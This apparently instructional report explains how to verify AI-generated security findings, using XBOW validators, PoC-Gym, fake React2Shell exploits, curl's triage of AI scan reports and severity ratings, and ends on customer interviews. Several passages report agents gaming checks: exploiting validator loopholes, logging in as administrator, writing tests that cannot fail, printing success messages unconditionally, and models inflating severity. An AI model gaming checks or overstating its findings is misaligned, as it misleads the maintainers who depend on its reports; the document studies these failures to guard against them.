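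XBOW, a company that builds AI agents to find vulnerabilities, has extended mechanical testing to many web flaws. It uses *validators*, which Dolan-Gavitt describes in the 2025 Black Hat talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. The agent must supply a particular kind of evidence, and a validator, an ordinary program with no AI in it, tests it.

Suppose Badge has a website that looks up visitors in a database, and an agent reports that an attacker can insert commands into the query (SQL injection). The validator requires two web requests from the agent, one that should make the database wait for one second and another that should make it wait for five. It sends both requests itself and times the replies. If they arrive after 1.2 and 5.2 seconds, the difference is 4.0 seconds, as expected if the claim is true. If the site takes five seconds to answer any request, the difference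 is close to zero. One delayed reply could still produce a similar difference, so it makes sense to send several pairs in random order.

For flaws that reveal private data, XBOW plants a *canary*, a long random string in a place the attacker shouldn't be able to read. A tester could hide one in customer B's report and give the agent customer A's login. If the agent returns the string, it has read the report, because the string is too long to guess. After people placed canaries by hand in Redmine, a project-management program, XBOW's agent found a way around the program's access rules.

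A validator's design determines which mistakes it makes. To prove that an attacker can read any file on a server, an agent could supply a request that returns the server's list of user accounts. This test is easy to pass, but every Linux machine has such a list, so the list returned may not be the server's. Because of a typo, one agent read the list on its own machine instead. A stricter validator requires a script that returns any file the validator specifies. Few false claims will pass, but the agent may fail to write the script for a real flaw, particularly if the flaw exposes only some files.

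Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are real. A lenient validator that passes 95% of real claims and 5% of false ones will let through about 48 of each. A strict one that passes 70% of real claims and 0.5% of false ones will let through 35 real claims and about 5 false ones, but it will reject 15 real claims. The lenient validator is better if engineers can review 95 claims and a missed flaw would do serious damage. A company that sends its findings to outside maintainers should prefer the strict one.

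Agents also found loopholes in the validators. XBOW's validator checks whether an attacker can run a script in a visitor's browser by opening a web address and watching for a message box. Its developers forgot to check the type of address, and the agent submitted one that opened the message box without any flaw in the target site.

Dolan-Gavitt's slides describe an exception to the "zero false positives" in the talk's title. Many home storage devices are designed to let their owner read every file, so the agent can return the canary without finding a vulnerability. XBOW also learned to change default passwords before a test, because agents otherwise "solved" the task by logging in as the administrator. The method still works on a large scale. XBOW used planted canaries and other validators to test ready-made web applications from a public library. By the time of the talk, it had reported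 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more waiting.

### Working demonstrations that prove nothing

An agent whose task is to produce a working attack can succeed without finding a flaw. Besides editing the source code, Cloudflare's agents wrote tests that couldn't fail. One such test amounted to "exec() executes things, therefore critical vulnerability", although exec() is meant to execute commands. Other demonstrations started by giving the attacker the access the attack was supposed to gain, such as by showing that an attacker with permission to write to a database can write to it.

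To prevent these empty findings, Cloudflare requires an agent to name the attacker and the boundary. When an agent proposes a fix, the test must also fail before the change and pass after it.

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written exploits that appear to work are fake. Three AI models wrote exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. In 116 of 338 runs, the exploit passed the automatic checks, one of which was whether it printed a success message. Gezgin and colleagues then recorded which lines of the target program each exploit had executed. Only 65 of the 116 had reached the vulnerable code.

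Fake successes were less common under a stricter check. When an exploit only had to finish normally and print a required message, 30 of 52 apparent successes (58%) never reached the vulnerable code. When it also had to reach a line that an analysis tool had marked as suspicious, the figure was 21 of 64 (33%). The models in the second set of runs also got more information about the program, so the stricter check may not explain the whole drop. The remaining 65 apparent successes across both sets may also include some fakes, since a program can execute vulnerable code without exploiting it.

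The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Newer ones may produce fakes less often, or fakes that are harder to detect, but the kinds that Gezgin and colleagues found are still worth knowing. Some scripts attacked their own imitation of the vulnerable code. Others printed the success message whether or not the attack had worked, or merely used a function of the program as its developers intended.

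Similar problems occur in other languages. *Prototype pollution* is a JavaScript flaw that lets an attacker change a template shared by all objects in a program. *PoCGen* (2025) counts an exploit as false if the script changes the template directly, because any script can do that to itself. *SmartPoC* (2025), which tests programs that run on blockchains, warns that a model can redefine a key function of the target and then exploit its own version. Experts agreed that more than 98% of the flaws SmartPoC confirmed were real, so good safeguards can make such cases rare.

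The table shows how each kind of faulty proof might look for Badge, and a check that would expose it.

| Faulty proof | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The agent shrinks the memory to 4 bytes and enters "Alice" | Run the same input on an untouched build |
| The script copies Badge's loop and overflows the copy | Run it with version 1.4, where it will still "succeed" |
| The script always prints "vulnerable" | Enter "Ada" |
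| The script passes a 12-letter name directly to the loop, although the entry form cuts names to 11 letters | Enter the name through the form |
| An administrator deletes Badge's files | State what access the attacker starts with |

Baxevanis's team often sees the fourth kind, in which a reproducer builds a value that no real input could produce. When the team uses agents to prove that code is correct, it also gets empty proofs. A proof that Badge never overflows with names of up to 11 letters is valid and would pass a proof checker, but it doesn't cover the longer names that cause the overflow.

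A separate agent that reruns each demonstration can catch many of these fakes. Zhao and colleagues built a system that checks the facts in a report, writes a proof and has another agent run and examine it. The system rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and produced 37% more valid proofs for real bugs. It found 121 new bugs from more than 2,000 unreliable reports about programs such as Firefox and SQLite, and the developers had confirmed 108 of those bugs.

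### The fake exploits for React2Shell

A proof that doesn't work can also make a vulnerable system look safe. On December 3, 2025, Meta disclosed a critical flaw in the server-side part of React, a widely used tool for building websites. The researchers who found the flaw named it React2Shell. It let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, according to Sylvie Mayer's website, sylvie.fyi. Mayer worked on the discovery with Lachlan Davidson.

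Supposed exploits appeared within hours. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) warned early on December 4 (UTC) that many were not genuine. They worked only if a website's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, such as one that runs system commands. Allowing this would be unsafe on any website, and the real flaw didn't require it. Some publications and vulnerability databases had already referred to the fakes.

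The equivalent for Badge would be to add a "crash" button, press it and announce an exploit. A normal copy of Badge has no such button, so the exploit does nothing, and the owner may conclude that the copy is safe even though a 12-letter name would still overflow its memory. Davidson feared the same mistake with React2Shell, and also that companies would be unprepared when a real exploit came out.

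A working exploit for React2Shell came out about 30 hours after the vulnerability was disclosed. In *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, Baines describes the exploits published before it as almost entirely useless AI-generated code. Baines works for VulnCheck, which reviews published exploits by hand. By noon on December 10, VulnCheck had accepted 128 React2Shell exploits and blocked 127.

An owner who wants to test a server with a published exploit should first try it on a standard installation of a version known to be vulnerable. If the exploit fails there, its failure on the owner's server doesn't show that the server is safe. The installation must be standard because fake exploits would appear to work on one with dangerous functions switched on.

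Scanners that looked for unpatched servers made the opposite mistake, flagging servers that were, as far as Davidson knew, still protected. Some hosting companies had added protection that the scanners couldn't detect. Davidson couldn't share a reliable method for checking whether a server was vulnerable at the time, and recommended patching when in doubt.

### How many runs are enough

Some real bugs occur only in some runs. Suppose a later version of Badge prints two badges at once, and one task may free memory that the other is still reading, depending on which task is faster. Serebryany and colleagues note that AddressSanitizer may detect such an error in some runs and miss it in others.

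If a bug appears in a fraction q of runs, and the runs are independent, it passes a rule that requires it to appear in all three of three runs with probability q³. At q = 50%, that is 12.5%. The chance of seeing the bug at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the bug | Chance of three in three | Chance of at least one in three | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
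| 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 5 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 27% | 29 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 3% | 299 |

The three-out-of-three rule rejects some dangerous flaws, because an attacker who can keep trying may be content with a 1% chance per attempt. It is still a sensible way to sort a large number of crashes, because a maintainer can confirm a reliable one quickly. The rule is also less strict for an agent that can try the same input repeatedly. In ten separate attempts at three in a row, a bug that occurs in half of runs has a 74% chance of passing at least once.

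For an intermittent bug, the engineer should report the count, such as 5 crashes in 10 runs, and run the harmless input the same number of times. If the harmless input causes no crashes, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If both inputs were equally likely to cause a crash, all five crashes would occur with the attack input only 1.6% of the time.

Repetition doesn't help against a faulty test. A script that always prints "vulnerable" will print it in 1,000 runs out of 1,000.

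### What a failed reproduction means

If the 12-letter name causes no alarm, the engineer knows only that this input didn't produce the claimed effect in this build, with these settings, in this number of runs. The flaw may not exist, but the input may also be wrong, the bug may be intermittent, or the sandbox may lack a part that the attack needs. Anthropic warns that leaving out a database or a message queue can hide bugs that exist in production.

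Security teams disagree about what to do with findings that lack a working proof. Cloudflare treats them as fake. Czarniak recommends discarding them automatically to save engineers' time, but warns that too much filtering can create a false sense of security. Anthropic would keep such findings and label them unproven.

All 20 vulnerabilities that Gezgin and colleagues tested were real, but their three models together reached the vulnerable code in only 12. A company following the strict rule of discarding every finding without a proof would have lost at least eight real flaws. Newer models would probably do better.

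Published vulnerabilities also often come without a demonstration that they can be exploited. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates from a sample of security notices that about half lacked one. Building a demonstration can be hard because a program may transform an attacker's input several times before it reaches the vulnerable line of code.

A failed attempt to reproduce a vulnerability is more informative once the engineer knows why it failed. Suppose Badge's entry form cuts every name to 11 letters before the copying starts. The engineer can then look for other ways to enter a name, such as importing a guest list. If the import skips the cut, the engineer can try the 12-letter name there. If the code cuts every name this way, however it is entered, the claim is false for that version.

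If the cause remains unknown, the engineer should record the finding as "not reproduced", along with the version, settings, inputs and number of runs. Badge's maintainer could reasonably add the missing length check anyway, since it would take only a few minutes.

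## Judging severity, checking the fix and reporting the bug

Suppose the 12-letter name sets off the alarm on every run of an untouched copy of Badge 1.3, and a colleague gets the same result. The engineer has proved that Badge has a bug. Whether the bug is also a vulnerability depends on what an attacker could do with it. If visitors enter their names on a public website, a stranger anywhere can corrupt the program's memory. But if Badge runs on one office computer and only people in that office can enter names, the only people who can trigger the overflow could already switch the computer off.

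### When a real bug is not a vulnerability

As Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, curl's maintainers first decide whether a reported problem is a vulnerability. If it is, they rate it low, medium, high or critical. If the risk is too small for "low", they call it "just a bug" and fix it anyway.

A bug's severity depends heavily on what other conditions must hold before it can cause harm. Curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), a security notice, describes a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The bug occurs only if the application has switched on two features, one that lets a server send files nobody requested and one that shares connections between transfers. The application must also connect to a server that sends such a file, and accept the file. If one installation in 100 used each feature, independently of the other, one in 10,000 would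 use both. That would still be three million of curl's 30 billion installations, and the maintainers counted the flaw as a vulnerability.

One report concerned web addresses that begin with a dot, such as `https://.example.com/`. Curl accepted a certificate that should not have covered such an address. But the internet's naming system doesn't allow these names, so an attacker would almost always need access to the victim's machine to make the address lead anywhere. Curl's maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that decides such disputes, and it sided with curl in June 2026.

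To count as a vulnerability, a bug also has to let an attacker do something they couldn't already do. Curl's maintainers usually don't treat a crash caused by a malicious server as a vulnerability, because that server can already stall a transfer or send enormous amounts of data. Even a reliably reproducible crash may therefore be only a bug in curl, though the same crash could be an emergency in a program that monitors hospital patients.

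A vulnerability can also exist without a memory error. By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. AddressSanitizer would probably have missed most of the other 67.

### Curl's 45 reports from one scan

Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent curl its 45 reports in one email on November 5, 2026, with reproducers and in many cases suggested patches. Anthropic's analysis rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. Stenberg gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

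| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Backwards | 1 |

The backwards report described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw. Its suggested patch would have replaced that behaviour with a worse one, introducing the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Of the 45 reports in the email, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. The other 36 real problems were ordinary bugs. They made up 80% of the reports, compared with an average of about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call something a vulnerability. The difference may also be partly due to curl's maintainers, who had recently raised the bar for a low severity rating. The counts don't show how many of the 36 would have qualified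 as vulnerabilities under the old standard.

Most of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever complained about them, but they still created work. When Stenberg wrote about the scan, eleven of the bugs remained unfixed, and nobody had examined another 23 findings that Anthropic had labelled ordinary bugs. He is willing to reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this trivial.

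The May scan, in which five "confirmed" vulnerabilities shrank to one, followed the same pattern. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Anthropic's Mythos model was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports another interpretation, that the result reflects how secure curl is. Both explanations can be true, because fewer easy flaws remained after so many scans, and even a better model would have found less than its predecessors.

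The May report also stated that the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the scanned code very probably contained one. The next release, in June, fixed a use-after-free that had affected every version since 7.88.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in a catalogue kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute.

### The flaw that could run an attacker's code

On September 15, 2026, seven weeks before the 45 reports, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS-Scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. CVE-2026-92392 is another use-after-free, but this one could let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine. It involves HTTP/2, a web protocol that can carry several transfers over one connection. Stenberg describes the attack, which in simplified form goes like this:

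1. An application uses curl to upload data to the attacker's server.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
3. Curl shuts down the transfer but accidentally keeps a pointer to the memory that holds its details.
4. The application frees that memory and tells curl to clean up the rest.
5. During the clean-up, curl sends a request that reveals some of its memory addresses. It then stores the server's next data in the memory that the application has just freed.
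6. Curl follows the old pointer, expecting the address of one of its own functions, and instead runs code chosen by the attacker.

The addresses in step 5 matter because modern operating systems place programs at random positions in memory. Without these addresses, the attacker would have to guess where to point curl in step 6.

Curl's team rated the flaw high rather than critical. It reserves "critical" for flaws that a remote attacker can exploit easily, in a common configuration, without the user doing anything. For this attack to work, the victim must upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker must know the victim's processor type, and curl must reserve memory in a particular order that varies between Linux distributions and between applications. Even then, the attacker has room for only about 23 bytes of data. Stenberg expects most attempts to end in a crash.

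Under curl's policy, a high-severity flaw is "not hard" to exploit or trigger, but Stenberg calls the conditions for running code extremely difficult to meet. The team evidently gave weight to how bad a successful attack would be. That seems reasonable, but another team could have applied the same written definitions and chosen a different level.

The report came with a complete, reproducible test environment. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the new version would be released on October 14, with fixes for this flaw and 21 less serious ones. Judging OSS-Scanner only by the 11% from November would overlook its most valuable finding.

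### How 94% and 11% can both be right

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its own search for flaws in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
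| Patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reported findings had gone through the firms' review, so the rows don't form a single sequence. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings, and warns that these may include false positives.

Different definitions of a valid finding could explain most of the gap between Anthropic's 94% and curl's 11%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 94.2% as the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. A bug outside the project's threat model can therefore count as valid. Curl's 11% counts only the reports that maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. Counting every real problem in curl's 45 reports gives 91%, close to Anthropic's figure.

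The judges were also different. Anthropic has the firms reproduce each finding and decide whether it is real, usually before the maintainers have seen it. Maintainers know more about how people use their program. They also have to write the fix and the security notice if they accept a report, which gives them a reason to be strict.

How the findings were selected also matters. Anthropic says it prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, and the findings it has reported come from 680 projects. The curl reports came from one heavily tested project, and Anthropic had rated all but one of them low severity.

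For the same reason, the 94.2% may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. Between 16% and 99% of the full list could be valid, depending on how many of those are real. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports a similar caveat from Echo, a software supply chain company, about the figures for May. By then the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and judged 90.8% of those valid, but the 1,900 were probably not a random sample.

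Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings by November. The other 88% may still be real, because writing a patch takes time and maintainers hadn't yet acknowledged 1,452 of the reports. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than the firms' verdicts, though a slow one.

A patch doesn't prove that there was a vulnerability. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recounts a discussion about OpenSC, a library for smart cards. A proposed change replaced a standard text function, and its explanation mentioned that the function triggers alerts from code scanners. One participant took this to mean that the change would reduce the number of reports without necessarily making OpenSC safer.

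Other organisations publish similar counts, which need the same care. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes Microsoft's use of its MDASH system on Linux. Developers merged fixes for 38 of the 59 reported bugs (64%), and 33 received CVE numbers. Microsoft's researchers also demonstrated eight attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The 64% is much higher than Anthropic's 12%, but it comes from a small batch of reports for one project.

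The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that it has reported to open-source projects. It classes 1,357 as "reported + confirmed", 213 as having fixes that await a decision and 466 as having merged fixes. These three categories account for the whole total, which includes reports closed during triage, so some of the 1,357 "confirmed" bugs may be reports that maintainers rejected. The 466 merged fixes, or 23%, are easier to interpret because the projects accepted them.

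### Why severity ratings are often wrong

People use severity ratings to decide which flaw to fix first, so an inflated rating can delay more important work. Help Net Security reports that Echo reviewed 27 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's program that had CVE numbers by late May 2026. Echo compared the ratings from Anthropic's Mythos Preview with later ones from independent scorers and the maintainers.

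| Severity | Model's rating | Rating after review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The model had overstated the severity of 13 flaws and understated the severity of one, which was in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. Only one of the eight flaws it had rated critical kept that rating.

One of the others concerned Temporal, a system for running long sequences of tasks. The model described an attacker who could control other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw's severity low, at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker must already control an area of the system that holds a privileged internal credential. Even then, the attacker can reach only tasks they know about.

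The second case involved a flaw in MinIO, which stores files. The model rated it critical, reviewers at an outside security firm lowered it to high, and MinIO's maintainers settled on medium. An attacker must already have a master credential for the storage system and can only read data.

In both cases the model had found a real flaw but misjudged what access the attacker needed to start with. An engineer who has already written down the attacker's starting access can spot this error. The sample is small and includes only flaws that had already received CVE numbers, so 13 out of 27 is not a general error rate. Newer models may also be more accurate, although the November scan of curl suggests that models still overstate some findings.

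People also exaggerate severity, sometimes because they follow a formula. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. INCIBE lists a score of 9.8, or critical, for CVE-2026-10536, the use-after-free that curl fixed in June. Curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) says that an application is affected only if it uses one of two "extremely rarely used" options. Stenberg's announcement of the release lists four medium-severity vulnerabilities and none more severe, and this one isn't among the four.

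The gap is partly by design. Under the CVSS 3.1 rules, scorers should assume that the program already has whatever settings the attack needs, however few people use them. A score of 9.8 usually describes an attack over the network that is easy, needs no login and does the greatest possible damage. Marking the same attack as difficult lowers the score only to 8.1.

Curl's maintainers don't use CVSS, but they can't stop others from scoring curl's flaws. Stenberg says some companies have signed contracts that require them to deal with every scanner alert within a set number of days. These companies have to deal with a flaw scored 9.8 even if their software never uses the affected option.

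Linux developers don't seem to prioritize fixes by CVSS score. Przymus and Rykaczewski (2026) found a negligible association between a kernel vulnerability's score and the time until it was patched. The age of the kernel version was a better predictor, with newer versions getting fixes sooner. This could mean that developers sensibly ignore uninformative scores, or that some dangerous flaws wait too long.

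A company can make a severity rating more useful by considering how it uses the software. Openwall's (2026) report on Linux flaws begins by describing the affected systems. One description covers machines that open shared folders on a server someone else controls, and a flaw could let that server run code on them. Readers who recognise their own system should treat the fix as urgent, and everyone else can install it with their normal updates.

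### Testing the fix

A patch can stop the original input from crashing the program without removing the flaw. The patching stage of Anthropic's harness checks whether the patched program builds, whether that input still crashes it, and whether the project's existing tests still pass. A new agent then tries to find a way around the fix.

The engineer should also add a *regression test*, which stays in the project to catch the bug if it comes back. The test has to fail on the old code and pass on the new code, like the tests Cloudflare requires from its agents. Curl's maintainers added such tests when they fixed the leading-dot bug, although they didn't consider it a vulnerability.

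The table shows how five patches for Badge would behave. Each stops the alarm when someone types the 12-letter name at the entry form.

| Patch | 11 letters | 13 letters | 12 letters from an imported guest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve 13 bytes instead of 12 | Prints | Alarm | Prints |
| Make the entry form reject names over 11 letters | Prints | Rejects | Alarm |
| Reject names over 10 letters before copying | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
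| Cut names to 11 letters before copying | Prints | Prints a shortened name | Prints a shortened name |
| Reject names over 11 letters before copying | Prints | Rejects | Rejects |

The first two patches still allow a memory overflow, which a new attack should expose. The third is safe but rejects some names that fit. The existing tests will catch this only if one of them uses an 11-letter name.

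The fourth patch could pass every automatic check. The program never writes outside its memory, but a visitor called Constantinos gets a badge for "Constantino". A person who knows what Badge is for would probably notice the missing letter. The fifth patch is the safest of these, although the organisers may prefer larger badges.

Tests also can't catch a mistaken idea of what the program should do. If a model wrote a regression test for curl's backwards report based on the same misunderstanding, the test would fail on the correct code and pass once the patch had introduced the vulnerability. A reviewer therefore has to check the test's expected result against the documentation or the protocol's specification, and can't rely on the test going from fail to pass.

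The reviewer should also look for the same mistake elsewhere. When curl's maintainers publish a fix, other people now use AI to look for anything the fix missed and for similar errors in the rest of the code. After the HTTP/2 flaw, the maintainers continued replacing internal pointers with identifiers that curl looks up each time. This is slightly slower but protects against other mistakes of the same kind.

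A few of the AI-written patches in the November scan were almost exactly what curl needed and saved a lot of work, but more often a maintainer had to study a long report and write the fix. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers might not accept a patch even if it passes its tests. Many of the security teams it has worked with say triage and patching are their current bottlenecks.

### What a good report contains

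A good report can save the maintainers from repeating all this work. Stenberg, who has handled well over a thousand vulnerability reports for curl with his colleagues, wants the report's first paragraph to explain the problem and its consequences in a few sentences. He insists that a person write it, because someone who can't write it doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

A report on Badge could be this short:

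> In Badge 1.3 with default settings, a visitor who enters a name of 12 or more letters can make the program write past the end of its memory, which can crash the check-in desk. The tests did not show that a visitor can do anything worse. The attached script triggers an AddressSanitizer error in all ten runs on a clean build, while an 11-letter name causes no error. The bug first appeared in version 1.1. The attached patch rejects names over 11 letters before copying them and includes a regression test that fails without the patch.

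The report describes a plausible consequence in its second sentence and what nobody has demonstrated in its third, so the maintainer can judge the severity without first having to correct for exaggeration.

The reproducer should run by itself, so that maintainers can watch the bug occur and later turn the script into a test. Without a reproducer, they have to write one themselves. They also need the earliest affected version for the public security notice, so that users can tell whether they are at risk. Stenberg finds a patch useful even if it gets only 80% of the way to a fix.

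Besides checking the documentation, the reporter should find out where the project wants reports. Someone with several findings should ask whether to send them separately, as a list or spread out over time. The reporter also has to stay available to answer questions, help improve the patch and check the security notice.

Companies increasingly insist on evidence. GitHub, which runs a bug bounty, welcomes AI-assisted findings if the reporter has reproduced them and included a working proof of concept. It doesn't want unchecked model output, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*. SRLabs, a security consultancy, would also accept a failing test, or an argument that traces how an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation.

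### GitHub's pilot with six projects

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tested having someone else check AI findings before maintainers see a report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out how to fix them, which took an average of about two days per project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.

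A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said it used to take 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report. At that rate, reading 99 reports takes 50 to 99 hours, and reading 2,000 raw findings would take at least 1,000 hours, spread over six teams made up partly of volunteers.

The 55 fixes in a short time are encouraging, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many flaws the maintainers would have fixed without the researchers' suggestions. All six projects were receiving support from a GitHub security fund, so their maintainers may have had more time for security than most maintainers do. Neither account includes the number of real flaws that the filtering removed.

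The method also moves the work to Microsoft's researchers, and most projects have no such team. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on how much time maintainers have, a limit that better reports can't remove.

### Do outside reports still deserve special treatment?

Open-source maintainers can usually ignore suggestions from strangers, but they have long treated vulnerability reports as an exception. Valsorda (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that a researcher who reported a flaw privately gave the project a rare insight and time to fix the problem before attackers learned of it. In return, maintainers owed the researcher a prompt answer and public credit.

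Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, thinks that AI has removed both reasons. Maintainers and attackers can both find many of the same flaws by running a model, so keeping a report secret delays attackers less than it used to. The ability to tell which findings are real is now scarce. Valsorda doubts that an unknown outsider can help with that, because sorting through a security inbox takes about as much effort as sorting through a model's raw output.

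Days earlier, Valsorda had argued that curl went too far by refusing vulnerability reports for a month. He was still uncomfortable ignoring reports, but could no longer argue that answering them was the best use of a maintainer's time.

The best counterexample is the HTTP/2 flaw, which Anthropic reported to curl less than three months later. Several AI tools had already searched curl's code, but its maintainers still learned about the flaw from an outsider. The reproducible test environment also let the maintainers check the claim without trusting the sender. Valsorda's argument is stronger for a report that contains only a model's description, which the maintainers could have generated themselves.

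He also concedes that not everyone has access to the best models, though he expected freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. Until they do, a report from someone with a stronger model can contain something the maintainers couldn't have found.

Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, reports that more projects are opening private reporting channels and that researchers are using them at record levels. This growth shows demand for confidentiality, but the record number of reports could equally be part of the overload that Valsorda describes.

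As a compromise, curl's maintainers handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public but still handle high and critical ones in private. In recent years they could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity, so the private channel should now receive far fewer reports.

Someone may post a serious flaw in public because they think it is minor. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem. The review of 27 vulnerabilities supports him, with 13 overstated ratings and only one understated. But a mistake is still possible, and a flaw that lets attackers run code can do a lot of damage in a few weeks. Reporters who are unsure how serious a flaw is can still report it privately first.

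The release schedule partly determines how much extra time attackers get to exploit the minor flaws. The maintainers merge a fix as soon as it works, but most users have to wait for the next release, and releases are normally eight weeks apart. Under the old policy, curl already merged fixes for minor flaws before the release, so a skilled attacker could have studied those changes. The new policy makes this easier by adding a public explanation of each flaw, usually before a fix exists.

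In exchange, outsiders can challenge a severity rating, propose a better patch or point out a similar mistake before the release instead of afterwards. Each report still takes as much work as before, so the change will reduce the maintainers' workload only if enough outsiders do this. The maintainers can't ignore the minor flaws either, because if they refuse to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign one.

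## Interviewing real customers

Unlike an engineer testing Badge, a founder can't reproduce a dental practice in a sandbox. To check the AI-generated claim that missed appointments are "a major pain point", the founder has to talk to the people who deal with them. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, built a method called *customer development* around such conversations. In *Customer development fireside chat* (2009), Blank argues that most founders start with guesses and can't test any of them without leaving the building.

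### What an interview can establish

An interview can show whether a practice has the problem, how it copes now and what that costs, but not how many practices will buy. O'Reilly's *Customer Discovery, Phase Two*, a chapter of a startup manual, tells founders to find out whether they understand the problem, whether enough people care about it to support a huge business, and whether those people would tell their friends. A dozen interviews can teach founders a lot about the problem. Finding out whether enough people care takes a much larger sample, and nobody knows yet whether they would recommend a product that doesn't exist.

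Relying on customers' promises about the future is especially risky. In *The Mom Test*, a handbook on talking to customers, Fitzpatrick (2013) recalls that the first startup he worked for believed people who said they would definitely buy, and lost about $10 million.

### Whom to interview

The founder has already defined the customers in the written claim as independent practices with one to three dentists and a receptionist who still phones patients to remind them of appointments. The founder can pick practices at random from the professional register, call them and ask how many dentists work there and how they reminded today's patients. Neither question reveals which answer the founder hopes for.

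Friends are poor interviewees because they want to be kind. Tilburg University lists conversations with friends and family among the methods Blank warns against. Fitzpatrick recommends ending every interview by asking who else to talk to. This produces more interviews quickly, but dentists tend to know dentists like themselves, so the founder should keep drawing most names from the register.

In a dental practice, the receptionist makes the phone calls and the owner pays for software. The founder needs to interview both, since a receptionist may hate a task that the owner never thinks about.

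The founder should also count refusals. If the founder calls 60 practices and 12 agree to talk, those 12 may care more about missed appointments than the other 48. Some who agree won't turn up. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) planned about 30 interviews between professional interviewers and homeowners, but completed only 24 because no-shows used up so much of the budget.

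### Asking about the last missed appointment

Fitzpatrick's rules are to talk about the customer's life instead of the idea, to ask about specific events in the past, and to listen more than talk. A model given a description of the reminder service may write an interview guide that breaks all three rules. The questions on the left are invented examples.

| Question a model might write | What is wrong with it | Better question |
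|---|---|---|
| How frustrating are missed appointments for your practice? | It assumes that they are frustrating | When did a patient last miss an appointment, and what did you do? |
| Would you use a service that reminds patients automatically? | Saying yes is polite and costs nothing | How did you remind the patients who came in today? |
| Would $99 a month be a fair price for fewer missed appointments? | It asks for an opinion about an imaginary purchase | What have you tried so far to reduce missed appointments, and what did it cost? |

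Constable's *12 Tips for Customer Development Interviews (revised)* similarly advises interviewers to keep questions short, leave out the answer they hope to hear, and avoid rushing to fill a pause, because the customer may have more to say.

Asking potential customers what they have already done about a problem can reveal that it matters less to them than they say. One told Fitzpatrick he would definitely pay to solve a problem, but had never searched for a solution. Another called a problem a "DISASTER", then admitted that a few interns were handling it well.

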